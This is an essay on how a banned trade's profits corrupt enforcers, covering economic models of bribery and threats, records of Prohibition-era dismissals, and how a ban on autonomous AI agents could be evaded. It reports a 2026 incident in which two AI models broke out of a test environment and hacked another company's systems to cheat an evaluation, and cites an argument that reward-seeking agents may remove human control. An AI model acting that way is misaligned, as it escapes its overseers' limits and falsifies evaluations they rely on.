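# Corruption and capture of enforcers by the profits of a banned trade, from Prohibition to a ban on autonomous AI agents

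## The people a ban depends on and the ways they can be corrupted

Corruption of enforcement is the use of money, favours or threats to keep people whose job is to enforce a law from enforcing it. Bans on profitable goods are particularly vulnerable because violators can spend part of their profits on corrupting the people who are supposed to stop them. Most of what is known about this comes from bans on alcohol and drugs. The question now also applies to artificial intelligence, because lawmakers and researchers have recently proposed banning some of the most capable or most autonomous systems.

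An inspector who earns $60,000 a year might find an illegal distillery that clears $500,000 a month. His report will close the distillery unless he leaves out a page. The owner could give him one month's profit, which is more than eight years' salary, and make it back the next month. The inspector may still refuse because he is honest, or because he fears prison or losing his job. But the owner can afford to make the offer again, to him or to his colleagues. The owner wants to buy the inspector's discretion, meaning his room to decide the case either way.

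### Bribery, extortion, coercion and capture

An enforcer is anyone whose honest work a ban depends on. Enforcers include police officers, inspectors and judges, as well as private parties with legal duties, such as a bank that must report suspicious payments.

Bribery is payment to an enforcer for overlooking or assisting a violation. The payment can be cash, a loan or the promise of a job. In extortion, the enforcer demands payment under threat of using his powers, and he can do this even to a business that has broken no law. A distiller who pays the same officer every month may not know whether he is buying a favour or avoiding a punishment. Coercion is a threat against the enforcer, usually of violence to him or his family, but sometimes of exposure, which a briber can threaten once the officer has taken a single bribe.

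Capture is a lasting condition in which an agency or government serves those it is meant to police. Bribes can cause it, but so can lobbying, campaign donations and the prospect of a well-paid job in the industry, which are all legal in many countries.

How far up the corruption goes matters a good deal. An officer who takes money on his own account has to hide it from his superiors, who can dismiss him. Where officials regularly sell immunity to an illegal business, commonly called a protection racket, the superiors may take a share, and an honest officer risks being transferred. A government can go further and change the rule by writing an exemption, narrowing a definition or cutting the inspectors' budget. The conduct is then no longer a violation, and a court probably has nothing to try.

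### Drexler's services and the idea of an agent ban

The AI proposal has its roots in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Drexler argued that advanced AI is better pictured as "comprehensive AI services" than as what developers are usually imagined building, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a single agent that improves itself and pursues goals in the world. Each service does a bounded task on request, such as translating a text, designing a spacecraft or driving a car. The generality comes from a further service that develops new services. A user states a need, and a largely automated process of design, testing and upgrading produces a system that meets it.

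On this model, improvement happens in the development process rather than inside the product. Developers can test components separately, limit the information each one receives, and have independently built systems check one another's work for faults. The services can include agents with stable, bounded jobs, but not self-modifying agents with open-ended goals. Drexler concludes that such self-modifying agents offer "no compelling value", since military and economic competition reward the service delivered, whatever kind of system delivers it.

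Drexler's own report gives reasons to doubt that a ban on open-ended agents would have few enemies, or that breaking it would bring too little profit to fund bribes. He thinks it likely that someone will build AGI "unless actively prevented", because the wish to do so is widespread and advanced services would make it easier. He also considers people who might build agents to pursue open-ended goals, such as maximizing money, a particularly difficult problem. Even if services met all of an economy's needs, one owner might still prefer an agent that he could tell to make money and then leave alone. He could pay bribes out of his own gain even if society gained nothing from the agent or lost by it.

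Drexler proposes defence rather than a ban. His plan is to use very capable AI to rehearse attacks and countermeasures, put security systems in place before dangerous agents appear, and then keep up surveillance and physical security. The ban, a further step that a reader of his report might take, would be an international rule that permits AI services but forbids anyone to build or run autonomous agents. These are AI systems that act over long periods to pursue open-ended goals with little human direction.

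Other researchers have come closer to asking for such a rule. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) argued that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They reasoned that an agent trained to maximize a reward has an incentive to remove humans from control, because humans might withhold the reward, and that tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable system. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) opposes developing systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and favors semi-autonomous systems that people keep some control over. *Position* (2025) proposes basing the regulation of agents on the sequences of actions that a system carries out autonomously.

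These are different lines, and Drexler warns that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. A system that orders office supplies when asked is a service. One that has run a company's purchasing for six months, choosing suppliers and renegotiating contracts as it goes, is harder to classify, and an official would have to decide. A vague boundary gives that official more discretion, and so more decisions he could take bribes for.

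### Whether any such ban exists

No jurisdiction is known to have banned AI agents as of early December 2026. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest AI law in force, prohibits only particular practices. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the prohibitions cover systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, and some kinds of social scoring. Providers of the most advanced models must take measures against loss of human control, among other risks, but agents remain legal. California's limit is much narrower. Hale (2026) reported in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* that AI alone may no longer discipline or fire workers there. Argentina is moving in the opposite direction. In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent the Senate a draft law that would create a corporate category for businesses operated by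 AI, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026).

The closest proposals target superintelligence. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the banned technology as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who try to evade the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements to the same end. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President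 Trump had told the United Nations that same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

A British bill is no more likely to pass. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The long title of ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI, as well as "monitoring and control powers". *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not back the bill, though it is considering narrower measures on national security.

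A superintelligence ban and an agent ban would forbid different things. The American bill defines its target mainly by capability, so it could well outlaw the superintelligent services that Drexler wants to permit, and it might allow a mediocre agent that runs unattended for a year. It also covers some behaviour through a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that AI already in use has these traits by the sponsors' own account. If so, officials at the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which existing products may stay on the market. They would also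 review companies' plans before development and give final approval before public release, and each of these decisions would be worth a great deal to the applicant.

### Inspectors, cloud providers and laboratory insiders

An agent ban would rest on three groups of people, who see different things and would hear from different buyers.

Inspectors would visit data centres and laboratories, read records and test models. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, they would begin with continuing physical access to AI chips. An inspector can count the chips and ask for the logs. He would find it harder to establish what a running system is doing, since the same model may answer questions for one customer and work unattended for another. He could let a violation through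 by accepting a log without checking it, by warning the site of a surprise visit, or by recording an agent as a service. The site's operator is the most likely to pay him to do so. The host government may also want him to look away, and it can promote or threaten him if he is one of its citizens.

The closest thing to such an inspectorate today is probably the EU's AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents, conduct evaluations, request access to the most advanced models, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the staff of the evaluation unit at 36. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the largest fine would be $300 million, or more than $8 million for each member of that unit. This gives an idea of what a lenient finding could be worth, but it is not evidence that any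 of them is corrupt.

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which large AI models run. A provider knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but often not what the computation is for. It could let through a customer with a false identity, or a large job split between accounts to keep each one below a reporting limit. The customer need not offer a bribe, because the rent already gives the provider a reason to let this happen. Suppose a compliance officer notices that one account has run the same workload for eleven weeks without anyone logging in. He ought to ask why, but a colleague in sales mentions that it is the largest account in the region, so he accepts a one-line explanation, and the ban fails without anyone having offered him anything.

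Laboratory insiders, the employees and contractors with access to a laboratory's models, code or records, see the most. They may know what a system was trained to do, how it behaved in tests and what the company left out of its filings. Stan reports, for example, that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment and hacked into the production systems of another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. An insider could soften the record of such an event or say nothing about it. An insider could also copy the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model, and sell them to a rival company, a foreign state or a criminal group. The insider's own employer is the most likely to pay for silence, through salary and shares.

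Insiders are also best placed to report a violation, and some of them want stricter rules. Cappelletti reported that an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer publicly supported the Sanders and Casar bill. Their support is weak evidence of how their colleagues would behave under a ban, when speaking up could end their careers. The think tank IFP has recommended that Congress protect whistleblowers by law and give the US government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year.

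The number of these people a violator must corrupt depends on the violation. A laboratory that runs a forbidden agent on its own machines needs its staff to keep quiet and the inspector to miss it. Someone who buys stolen weights needs one insider to steal them, and then either a cloud provider that does not ask what he is running or enough chips of his own.

### Why corruption is hard to measure

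Bribery is less visible than most crimes because it leaves no obvious victim to complain. Both parties gain from the bribe, and both may go to prison if it comes out. Extortion is somewhat more visible because the person who pays has a grievance, but he often has an illegal business to hide. Legal forms of capture do not appear in crime records.

The number of corruption cases that come to light depends on how hard investigators look. Imagine two agencies with 1,000 officers each. In the first, investigators catch 5% of the 100 officers who take bribes, or five. In the second, they catch half of the 20 who do, or ten. The second agency looks twice as corrupt, though it has a fifth as many corrupt officers. In a thoroughly captured agency, where the investigators also take a share, the count may be zero. Figures such as the number of agents dismissed from the American Prohibition service are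 therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate, and they include only cases that superiors chose to act on.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. A government that brings in a ban often hires new enforcers and new investigators together, so a rise in recorded cases may reflect more bribery, more searching, or simply more officers to bribe.

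## Economic models of bribed and threatened enforcers

Economists usually treat taking a bribe as a gamble in which an enforcer risks his job for money. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) asked how much an enforcer would have to earn for this to be a bad gamble. Later economists have added rewards, threats and dishonest colleagues to their model.

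### The pay that keeps an officer honest

Suppose an officer earns w and could earn v in another job. Someone offers him a bribe b. If he takes it, his superiors find out with probability p, and he then loses both the job and the bribe and has only v. With probability 1 − p nobody finds out, and he has w + b. If he refuses, he has w for certain. He does at least as well by refusing if

w ≥ pv + (1 − p)(w + b).

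Subtracting (1 − p)w from both sides gives pw ≥ pv + (1 − p)b. Moving pv to the left and dividing by p gives

w − v ≥ b(1 − p)/p.

The left side is the wage premium, the amount by which the officer's pay exceeds what he could earn elsewhere. Olken (2017) teaches the condition in this form to economics students at MIT in *Corruption Lecture*.

If the chance of detection is 0.5, the premium needed to deter an officer from taking a $1,000 bribe is $1,000. At 0.1 it is $1,000 × 0.9/0.1, or $9,000, and at 0.01 it is $99,000. The premium rises this fast as detection becomes less likely because the officer loses it only when his superiors catch him.

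The premium also rises in proportion to the bribe, so it has to be large when the banned trade is lucrative. If a distiller offers the inspector on $60,000 a year one month's profit of $500,000, and the chance of detection is 10%, only a premium of $4.5 million would keep him honest on financial grounds alone. If his job is worth $20,000 more to him than the next best one, the chance of detection would have to be about 96%. The model somewhat overstates the difficulty because it has a single period, whereas a real inspector who loses his job loses the premium for the rest of his career. Over twenty years the premium would come to $400,000, ignoring interest, and the required chance of detection would fall to about 56%, which is still far higher than most agencies could hope for.

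The threat of prison lowers the premium needed to keep an officer honest because it makes life after detection worse, which in the formula is the same as a lower v. Conscience also lowers the premium. In *Corruption in Developing Countries*, Olken and Pande (2012) give each official a "dishonesty cost" d, the sum that would just offset his discomfort at taking a bribe. The premium then need only be (b − d)(1 − p)/p. An officer with a d of $400 stays honest for a premium of $5,400 rather than $9,000, and one whose d exceeds the bribe refuses it at any wage.

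But d also affects who wants the job. If pay and detection are too low to keep everyone honest, a post with opportunities for bribes is worth more to people with few scruples, so more of them may apply. An agency that has tolerated bribery for ten years may therefore have staff who are harder to deter than the general population, and the same pay rise would reduce bribery less there than in a clean agency.

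### Bonds, deferred pay and rewards

Paying every officer a large premium is expensive and makes people compete for the job. Becker and Stigler proposed charging each recruit an entrance fee equal to the premium, $9,000 in the first example, as a bond for good behaviour. He gets the money back through higher pay for as long as he keeps his post. Over his career he earns no more than the market wage, but at any point he would lose the remaining higher pay if he were dismissed.

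In principle, the state could then save almost all the cost of checking on its officers by auditing very rarely and charging a very high entrance fee. But Olken points out that a government holding large entrance fees has a reason to dismiss officers without cause and keep the money. Recruits would expect this, and applicants for a job as a distillery inspector could not post a $4.5 million bond anyway.

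Deferred pay avoids part of this problem, because the officer builds up the bond out of his wages. The employer pays him less than he is worth when he is young and more when he is old, or holds back a pension that he forfeits if he takes bribes. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus 2020) applies this theory of wage premiums to US state and local police. The protection is weakest for new recruits, who have little pension to lose. It also depends on officers believing that they will get the pension. Johnsen and Marcus give reason to doubt that they will, describing many of these pension funds as badly underfunded.

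Private employers face the same problem with theft by staff, and few rely on rare checks and ruinous penalties. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, asked why firms spend so much on monitoring workers when the simplest theory implies they should spend very little. The explanations they found most plausible were that the law limits the penalties an employer can write into a contract and that harsh penalties damage morale. Both probably apply to a public inspectorate too.

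Becker and Stigler's other remedy was to pay enforcers for results. Landes and Posner (1974), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, describe the proposal as a system in which private people and firms investigate offences and prosecute offenders, keeping the fine if they win and paying the defendant's legal costs if they lose. An enforcer who will collect $10,000 for a conviction has no reason to accept a $7,000 bribe, and an offender who faces a $10,000 fine has no reason to offer more than the fine. Landes and Posner note that England enforced much of its criminal law roughly this way for centuries, with bounties and shared fines, and gradually abandoned the practice in the nineteenth century.

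They object that the scheme produces too much enforcement. To save money on policing, a state may catch few offenders and set a high fine to make up for it. A private enforcer who keeps the fine sees only a high payment for each conviction, so he spends more on catching people, which is the expense the state wanted to avoid.

Garoupa and Klerman show in *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* that an enforcer and an offender can both gain from a bribe if the enforcer's reward is less than the fine, and that enforcers can profit by paying people to commit crimes if the reward is more than the fine. Garoupa and Klerman found examples of both in English history between 1200 and 1900. An enforcer paid per conviction also has a reason to let some crime continue, since he earns nothing if no one offends.

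A banned trade adds a further difficulty, because the violator stands to lose more than the fine. Conviction would close a distillery, so its owner would pay a bribe of up to the value of staying in business. An inspector whose reward equaled a $10,000 fine would still gain by taking a $500,000 bribe. The state would have to match the profits of the trade, either out of taxes or by letting the enforcer keep what he seizes.

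### Penalties at a discount

An offender who bribes an enforcer to avoid a fine still pays something, so bribery reduces deterrence without eliminating it. To calculate the reduction, Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, assume that the bribe is a share of the fine and that the share depends on the enforcer's bargaining power. If the fine is $10,000 and the share is 0.7, the offender pays a bribe of $7,000.

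In their worked example, people stand to gain anything from $0 to $2,000 by breaking the law, with every amount equally common, and enforcers catch 11% of those who do. If enforcers are honest, an offence costs $1,100 on average in fines, so the 45% of people who would gain more than that offend. If enforcers take bribes, the average cost of an offence drops to $770. Corrupt enforcers can also threaten to frame innocent people and make them pay $7,000 each. A law-abiding person has a 3.3% chance of this happening, so obeying the law costs $231 on average. Breaking the law then costs only $539 more than obeying it, and 73% of people offend.

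Polinsky and Shavell think bribery is worth punishing even where the state cannot stop it, because the penalty makes the original offence more expensive. Suppose the state fines both parties to a bribe $10,000, detects one bribe in ten and pays enforcers a small reward for reporting offenders. Bribery continues in this example, but the enforcer wants compensation for his risk and for the reward he gives up, so the bribe rises to $7,546. The offender also risks a fine for bribery. Together with slightly more detection of the original offence, these changes raise the average cost of breaking the law to $935, and the share of people who break it falls to 53%.

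The reward in that calculation is $638, although it would take $8,000 to end bribery completely. Polinsky and Shavell keep it low because an enforcer can also collect the reward by framing someone innocent. He has a 6% chance of being caught and fined $10,000 for this, so framing becomes profitable once the reward exceeds $638. Usually he could extort money just by making a credible threat to frame someone. When they changed the numbers so that bribes were smaller and innocent people were harder to frame, the best reward was $9,600. That reward ended bribery, but innocent people who encountered an enforcer paid him $9,386 not to frame them. Except in special cases, the state has to tolerate either bribery or the framing and extortion of innocent people.

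They also reach the odd conclusion that the state should not punish extortion. If it does, an enforcer who could profit from framing someone will frame him instead of extorting money from him, which leaves the victim worse off. This conclusion depends on assumptions that they question. If enforcers have to work to create opportunities for framing, or if some are bluffing, punishing extortion may do good.

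A state also cannot always restore deterrence by raising the fine. If bribes come to half the fine, doubling the fine would in theory restore the deterrent, but offenders cannot pay more than they own. In a very profitable trade, the amount an offender saves by paying a bribe instead of the fine matters less than the profit. A distiller who clears $500,000 a month and pays $50,000 of it to inspectors is in effect paying a 10% tax, and he will keep distilling.

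All of this assumes that the enforcer looks for violations. Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, drop that assumption. In their model, an inspector monitors pollution from a factory, and monitoring takes effort. They find that raising the penalty for corruption may increase pollution, because a corrupt inspector looks for violations partly in the hope of being bribed to ignore them. For example, an inspector might value the effort of each visit at $100 and find a violation on one visit in ten. If each violation brings him $2,000, after allowing for the risk of punishment, he expects $200 from a visit, so he goes. If a tougher penalty cuts the $2,000 to $800, he expects only $80 from a visit and stays in his office. The factory then faces neither a fine nor a bribe, so it pollutes more.

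Mookherjee and Png consider bribes an inefficient way to motivate an inspector and think society should eliminate them. But making bribes less attractive is dangerous if the inspector is given no other reason to look for violations. An agency that doubles its penalties for bribery should probably also check whether its inspectors are still making their visits.

### Bribes backed by threats

In the models so far, the enforcer could always refuse a bribe and keep his salary. In Colombia in the 1980s and 1990s, judges and officials working against the drug trade often could not, because traffickers offered them *plata o plomo* (silver or lead), meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this choice and its effect on who goes into public service.

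The model has two stages. In the first, people decide whether to apply for a public post or work in the private sector, where each earns a wage equal to his ability. The government hires the ablest applicant. People apply only if the post is worth at least as much to them as their private wage, so the ability of the person hired equals the value of the post. In the second stage, a pressure group wants a favour from the official and can offer a bribe b, threaten a harm t, or both.

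Taking the bribe costs the official an amount c, which covers his conscience, the effort of keeping it secret and the risk of exposure. If he accepts, he has w + b − c. If he refuses, the group carries out its threat and he has w − t. He accepts if

b ≥ c − t.

Without threats, the group has to pay the official the whole of c, the amount that the corrupt act costs him. Every dollar's worth of harm that it can credibly threaten reduces the bribe by a dollar. Suppose that the act costs the official $50,000 and the group threatens something that he would pay $30,000 to avoid. A bribe of $20,000 is then enough. A small bribe can therefore reflect the official's fear as well as a low c. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that this may help explain the old puzzle of why special interests seem to spend so little on politics compared with what they get.

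The group uses both bribes and threats because each becomes more expensive the more the group relies on it. Some officials cannot accept a bribe, because they are incorruptible or because someone is watching them, and the group then has to pay for the punishment it threatened. The combination still costs less than bribery alone, so favours that were not worth a full bribe become worth pursuing. More groups then try to corrupt officials, and corruption becomes more common.

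The official in the example is worse off whatever he does. If he refuses, he gets $60,000 − $30,000, and if he accepts, he gets $60,000 + $20,000 − $50,000. The post is worth $30,000 to him in both cases, so anyone who could earn more elsewhere will not apply. If groups could only offer bribes, it would be worth the full $60,000. Threats therefore lower the quality of officials, even though the group only wanted a favour and did not care who held the post. Giving officials more discretion can also drive able people away, because it increases what a group can gain from controlling them and so makes threats worthwhile for more groups.

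The damage can reinforce itself because less able officials may run a weaker police force, which makes threats easier to carry out and drives away capable people. Dal Bó and colleagues show that a country can get stuck in this condition, and that a temporary crackdown might be enough to get it out.

Some of their examples suggest how strong the effect can be. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla force involved in the drug trade, demanded that 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors resign. Within two months, two mayors were dead and 222 of the 463 had resigned. When Colombian court employees went on strike in 1989, they asked for bulletproof vests, armoured cars and metal detectors rather than higher pay.

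The Becker and Stigler condition helps to explain that choice. If a refusal brings a harm t, the officer has only w − t when he stays honest, and the premium has to satisfy

w − v ≥ [b(1 − p) + t]/p.

If the probability of detection is 0.1, an officer needs a wage premium of $9,000 to refuse a $1,000 bribe. If he is also threatened with harm that he would pay $1,000 to avoid, the premium rises to $19,000. The threat adds more than the bribe because the harm is certain if he refuses, while he loses the bribe only if he is caught. If the threat is to his life or his children, no salary is likely to be enough, and the money is better spent on guards.

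A group can threaten an official without violence, by using false accusations in court or in the press to ruin him. This is a reason to give officials legal immunity, although it protects dishonest officials from deserved prosecution as well as honest ones from malicious prosecution. Weak courts rarely catch the guilty and often let false charges proceed, so immunity there mostly helps the honest and makes officials more expensive to corrupt. Where courts work well, immunity mostly helps the dishonest and makes corruption more common, though it may still attract abler people. Dal Bó and colleagues mention Mario Blejer, the president of Argentina's central bank, who asked for immunity for the bank's directors during the banking crisis of 2002, partly because, he said, he could not recruit good people while banks found it so easy to sue their regulators. Congress refused and he resigned.

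### Buying three inspectors or finding one insider

These models include one enforcer, or one at a time. Most bans depend on several, so it matters whether a violator has to corrupt all of them or just one.

Suppose each person has a 5% chance of being corruptible, independently of the others. If three inspectors examine the same site and any one of them can expose it, the violator must corrupt all three. The chance that all three are corruptible is 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose any of fifty employees could copy and sell a secret. The chance that all fifty are honest is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one is willing to sell is about 92%.

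Making people more honest reduces the risk far more with the three inspectors than with the fifty insiders. If better pay and screening halve each person's chance of being corruptible to 0.025, the three inspectors fail once in 64,000 cases, an eightfold improvement, but the chance of a willing insider among the fifty only falls from 92% to 72%. To reach 10%, the employer would need people of whom only about one in 475 is corruptible. It would be easier to let fewer people near the secret. If five people had access instead of fifty, the chance of a willing insider would be 23%, even at the original 0.05 each.

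The buyer still has to find a willing insider, however, and every honest person he approaches may report him. If half of those who refuse report the offer, a buyer who approaches employees at random has about a 10% chance of reaching a willing one before somebody turns him in. If one in twenty reports it, his chance is about 51%. Protecting people who report bribes may therefore do more good than raising their pay, but such protection does not help when the insider seeks out the buyer.

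The price of corruption also depends on how many people the violator needs to bribe. Olken and Pande describe a result by the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, that a business needing permits from two officials who set their bribes separately pays more in total than it would to a single official who controlled both. When either official can issue the permit, they compete and the bribe falls. The same reasoning suggests that bribing three inspectors will be expensive if all of them must stay silent, while buying a secret will be cheap if several insiders can each sell it. Bardhan (1997), in *Corruption and Development*, mentions reports that overlapping local, state and federal agencies reduced police corruption over illegal drugs in the United States, because a trafficker had to persuade all of them. Garoupa and Klerman consider the extreme case, in which knowledge of an offence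 is widespread and anyone may prosecute. No number of bribes will then make the offender safe, so there is no reason to pay any.

The figure of one in 8,000 depends on the inspectors being independent. Three inspectors who share a boss, a government or a fear of the same gang are likely to be honest or corrupt together. In the extreme case, where either all three are corruptible or none is, they fail one time in 20, as often as a single inspector would.

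A milder case is more realistic. Suppose 41% of staff are corruptible in one agency in ten and 1% in the other nine, so that the average is still 5%. Three inspectors drawn at random from the same agency would then all be corruptible about once in 145 cases, 55 times as often as before. With the fifty insiders, the risk falls instead. If workplaces differ in the same way, the chance that a given one has a willing seller drops from 92% to about 46%, because corruptible people are concentrated in a few workplaces. Correlation therefore greatly weakens enforcement when a violator must bribe everyone, but helps it somewhat when he needs only one person.

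There are good reasons to expect corruption to be correlated among officials. Olken gives a simple model in which an officer's chance of detection equals the share of his colleagues who are honest. If 10% of colleagues are corrupt, a wage premium of $111 is enough to deter a $1,000 bribe. If 90% are corrupt, it takes $9,000. With the premium fixed at $1,000, an agency where more than half the officers are corrupt will drift towards complete corruption, and one where fewer than half are corrupt will drift towards complete honesty. Bardhan adds that an officer with many corrupt colleagues loses less reputation if exposed, and that people who want to pay bribes can more easily find a taker. He also describes models in which a corrupt superior covers up for his staff in return for a bribe.

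Inspectors from different agencies or countries would be less likely to become corrupt together. Adding a fourth inspector from the same office would help little, although it looks like a twentyfold improvement if you assume that each inspector's corruption is independent of the others'.

### What the models assume and cannot show

Some of the assumptions behind these results are doubtful. Becker and Stigler assume that an officer knows his chance of being caught and cares only about his average gain. Real officers may badly misjudge the odds. A risk-averse officer would need a smaller premium than the formula gives, while an officer with gambling debts might need a larger one.

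Polinsky and Shavell assume that a bribe takes place whenever both sides would gain from it, though they admit that it may not. An inspector who has taken money from a restaurant can come back for more, and an owner who expects this may refuse to pay at all. Each side may also misjudge what the other will accept. Both problems make bribery rarer than in the model, though a steady relationship between an officer and an illegal business can solve them. But Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the people who investigate bribery never take bribes, which makes the model too optimistic about an agency whose leaders are corrupt. Dal Bó and colleagues give the pressure group all the bargaining power and assume that officials believe its threats. They also measure ability by what a person could earn in private business, which may be a poor guide to whether that person would make a good judge.

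The models fit cash bribes better than legal forms of capture. Suppose the industry an inspector oversees offers him a well-paid job starting in two years. In the Becker and Stigler condition, the offer raises v, his earnings elsewhere, rather than counting as a bribe he might lose, and it may be legal. If v rises above w, the premium is negative and the threat of dismissal no longer deters him.

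Theory also cannot settle how much any of these effects matter in practice. Olken and Pande found relatively little evidence on whether higher pay reduces corruption, despite the attention the idea has received, and field tests of pay and audits have begun to fill only part of the gap. The probability of 0.05 in the examples about inspectors and insiders is illustrative, and nobody has measured it for any actual inspectorate. The chance of detection, p, is just as hard to measure. Historians can look up what a Prohibition agent earned and what he might have earned elsewhere, but they cannot calculate p without a count of the agents who took bribes and got away with it.

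## Official records of corruption under American Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from January 1920 until 1933. Congress gave most enforcement to a new Prohibition service in the Treasury Department. The *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931), by the National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement, is the fullest official account of how many people that service hired, paid and dismissed. It is usually called the Wickersham report, after the Commission's chairman, former Attorney General George Wickersham.

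### How the Commission gathered its evidence

The Commission's eleven members had investigators study the service's organization and staff. They heard from officials, prosecutors, senior police officers, doctors and employers, and wrote to governors, judges and police chiefs across the country. They also used the Commissioner of Prohibition's surveys of nearly every state, so their information on local conditions came partly from the agency they were judging.

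The Commission had no power to subpoena witnesses or put them under oath. Everyone it approached gave a statement, but a witness who had paid or taken bribes had no reason to mention them. One member, William Kenyon, a federal judge and former senator, wrote in his separate statement that the Commission could not grant immunity and had held its Prohibition hearings in secret. He thought only a congressional investigation could bring out the whole story. Much of the testimony he describes lacks names and places, so readers cannot check it.

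The Commission as a body opposed repeal, so it had little reason to exaggerate corruption. Its section on corruption is a single paragraph that mostly refers readers to a decade of court decisions. The detail is in the chapters on staff and industrial alcohol and in the members' separate statements, above all Kenyon's. Kenyon wanted to give Prohibition a further trial, so blaming its failure on bad staff suited his argument.

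### One dismissal for every eleven appointments

From the start of Prohibition to 30 June 1930, the service made 17,972 appointments and dismissed 1,604 people for cause, about one for every eleven appointments. Another 11,982 people left without prejudice. That leaves 4,386 people, exactly the staff number the Commission gives for that June, so the totals are at least consistent. The Mob Museum's *Prohibition Agents Lacked Training, Numbers to Battle Bootleggers* gives slightly different figures, 1,587 dismissals among 17,816 employees, but the proportion is the same.

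The figure of one in eleven somewhat understates the dismissal rate, because people still in the service in 1930 could still be dismissed later. Of the 13,586 who had already left, about 12% had been dismissed.

| Year to 30 June | All employees | Enforcement staff | Dismissals for cause | Dismissals per 100 enforcement staff | Turnover of enforcement staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 2,239 | 1,512 | 30 | 2.0 | 16% |
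| 1921 | 2,285 | 1,372 | 194 | 14.1 | 96% |
| 1922 | 3,573 | 2,435 | 158 | 6.5 | 50% |
| 1923 | 3,288 | 2,012 | 197 | 9.8 | 48% |
| 1924 | 3,261 | 1,939 | 159 | 8.2 | 28% |
| 1925 | 3,564 | 2,320 | 182 | 7.8 | 24% |
| 1926 | 3,390 | 2,150 | 108 | 5.0 | 50% |
| 1927 | 3,981 | 2,577 | 196 | 7.6 | 38% |
| 1928 | 3,846 | 2,355 | 197 | 8.4 | 34% |
| 1929 | 4,325 | 2,784 | 98 | 3.5 | 31% |
| 1930 | 4,386 | 2,836 | 85 | 3.0 | 23% |

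Dismissals fell from 194 in 1921 to 85 in 1930, while the staff nearly doubled. The lasting drop came only in 1929 and 1930; the service dismissed as many people in 1928 as in 1923.

The Commission warned that these figures include only misconduct that superiors discovered, and only when they could prove it or the employee admitted it. It thought it impossible to say what share of all misconduct this was. The figures also leave out the Customs Service and the Coast Guard, which did much of the work against smuggling, and all state and local police.

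The figures are too high in one respect, because they include dismissals for theft, forgery, perjury and falsified records as well as for bribery and extortion, and the Commission did not count these grounds separately. The total of 1,604 is therefore not an estimate of the number of bribed agents, or even, strictly, a minimum.

Criminal convictions were much rarer than dismissals. General Lincoln Andrews, who took charge of enforcement at the Treasury in 1925, told a Senate committee that courts had convicted 148 officers and employees by the end of March 1926, some of them only for drunkenness or disorderly conduct. He counted 875 dismissals for cause up to that February, or about six for each conviction. The table gives 920 by June 1925, so the service's own counts differed. Most dismissed agents probably never received a criminal sentence.

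### Low pay, short service and political appointment

A dishonest agent risked losing a job that paid little. On 1 July 1920, 839 of the 943 agents earned between $1,200 and $2,000 a year, and only three earned more than $3,000. By 1930 a new agent started at $2,300 and could rise to $2,800. The Commission noted that the money available for corruption was out of all proportion to any salary the government could practicably pay. No realistic premium could therefore have satisfied the wage-premium condition.

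Few agents stayed long enough to have a career to lose. Turnover in the enforcement branch averaged almost 40% a year from 1920 to 1930, which implies an average stay of about two and a half years. A pay premium of $500 a year would then be worth about $1,250 in total to an agent, compared with $10,000 if he expected to stay twenty years.

Turnover was also high among supervisors. Between 1921 and 1925, 184 men held the 48 posts of state director. From April 1927 to July 1930, the 27 districts had 91 changes of administrator. In some districts administrators lasted six months on average, which left them little time to learn which of their agents were living beyond their pay.

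Congress had exempted the agents from the civil service rules, and politicians gave the posts to their supporters as rewards. According to the Mob Museum, some of the law's advocates argued that Congress might not have passed it without the exemption. If they were right, the weakness in enforcement came from a concession made to pass the ban.

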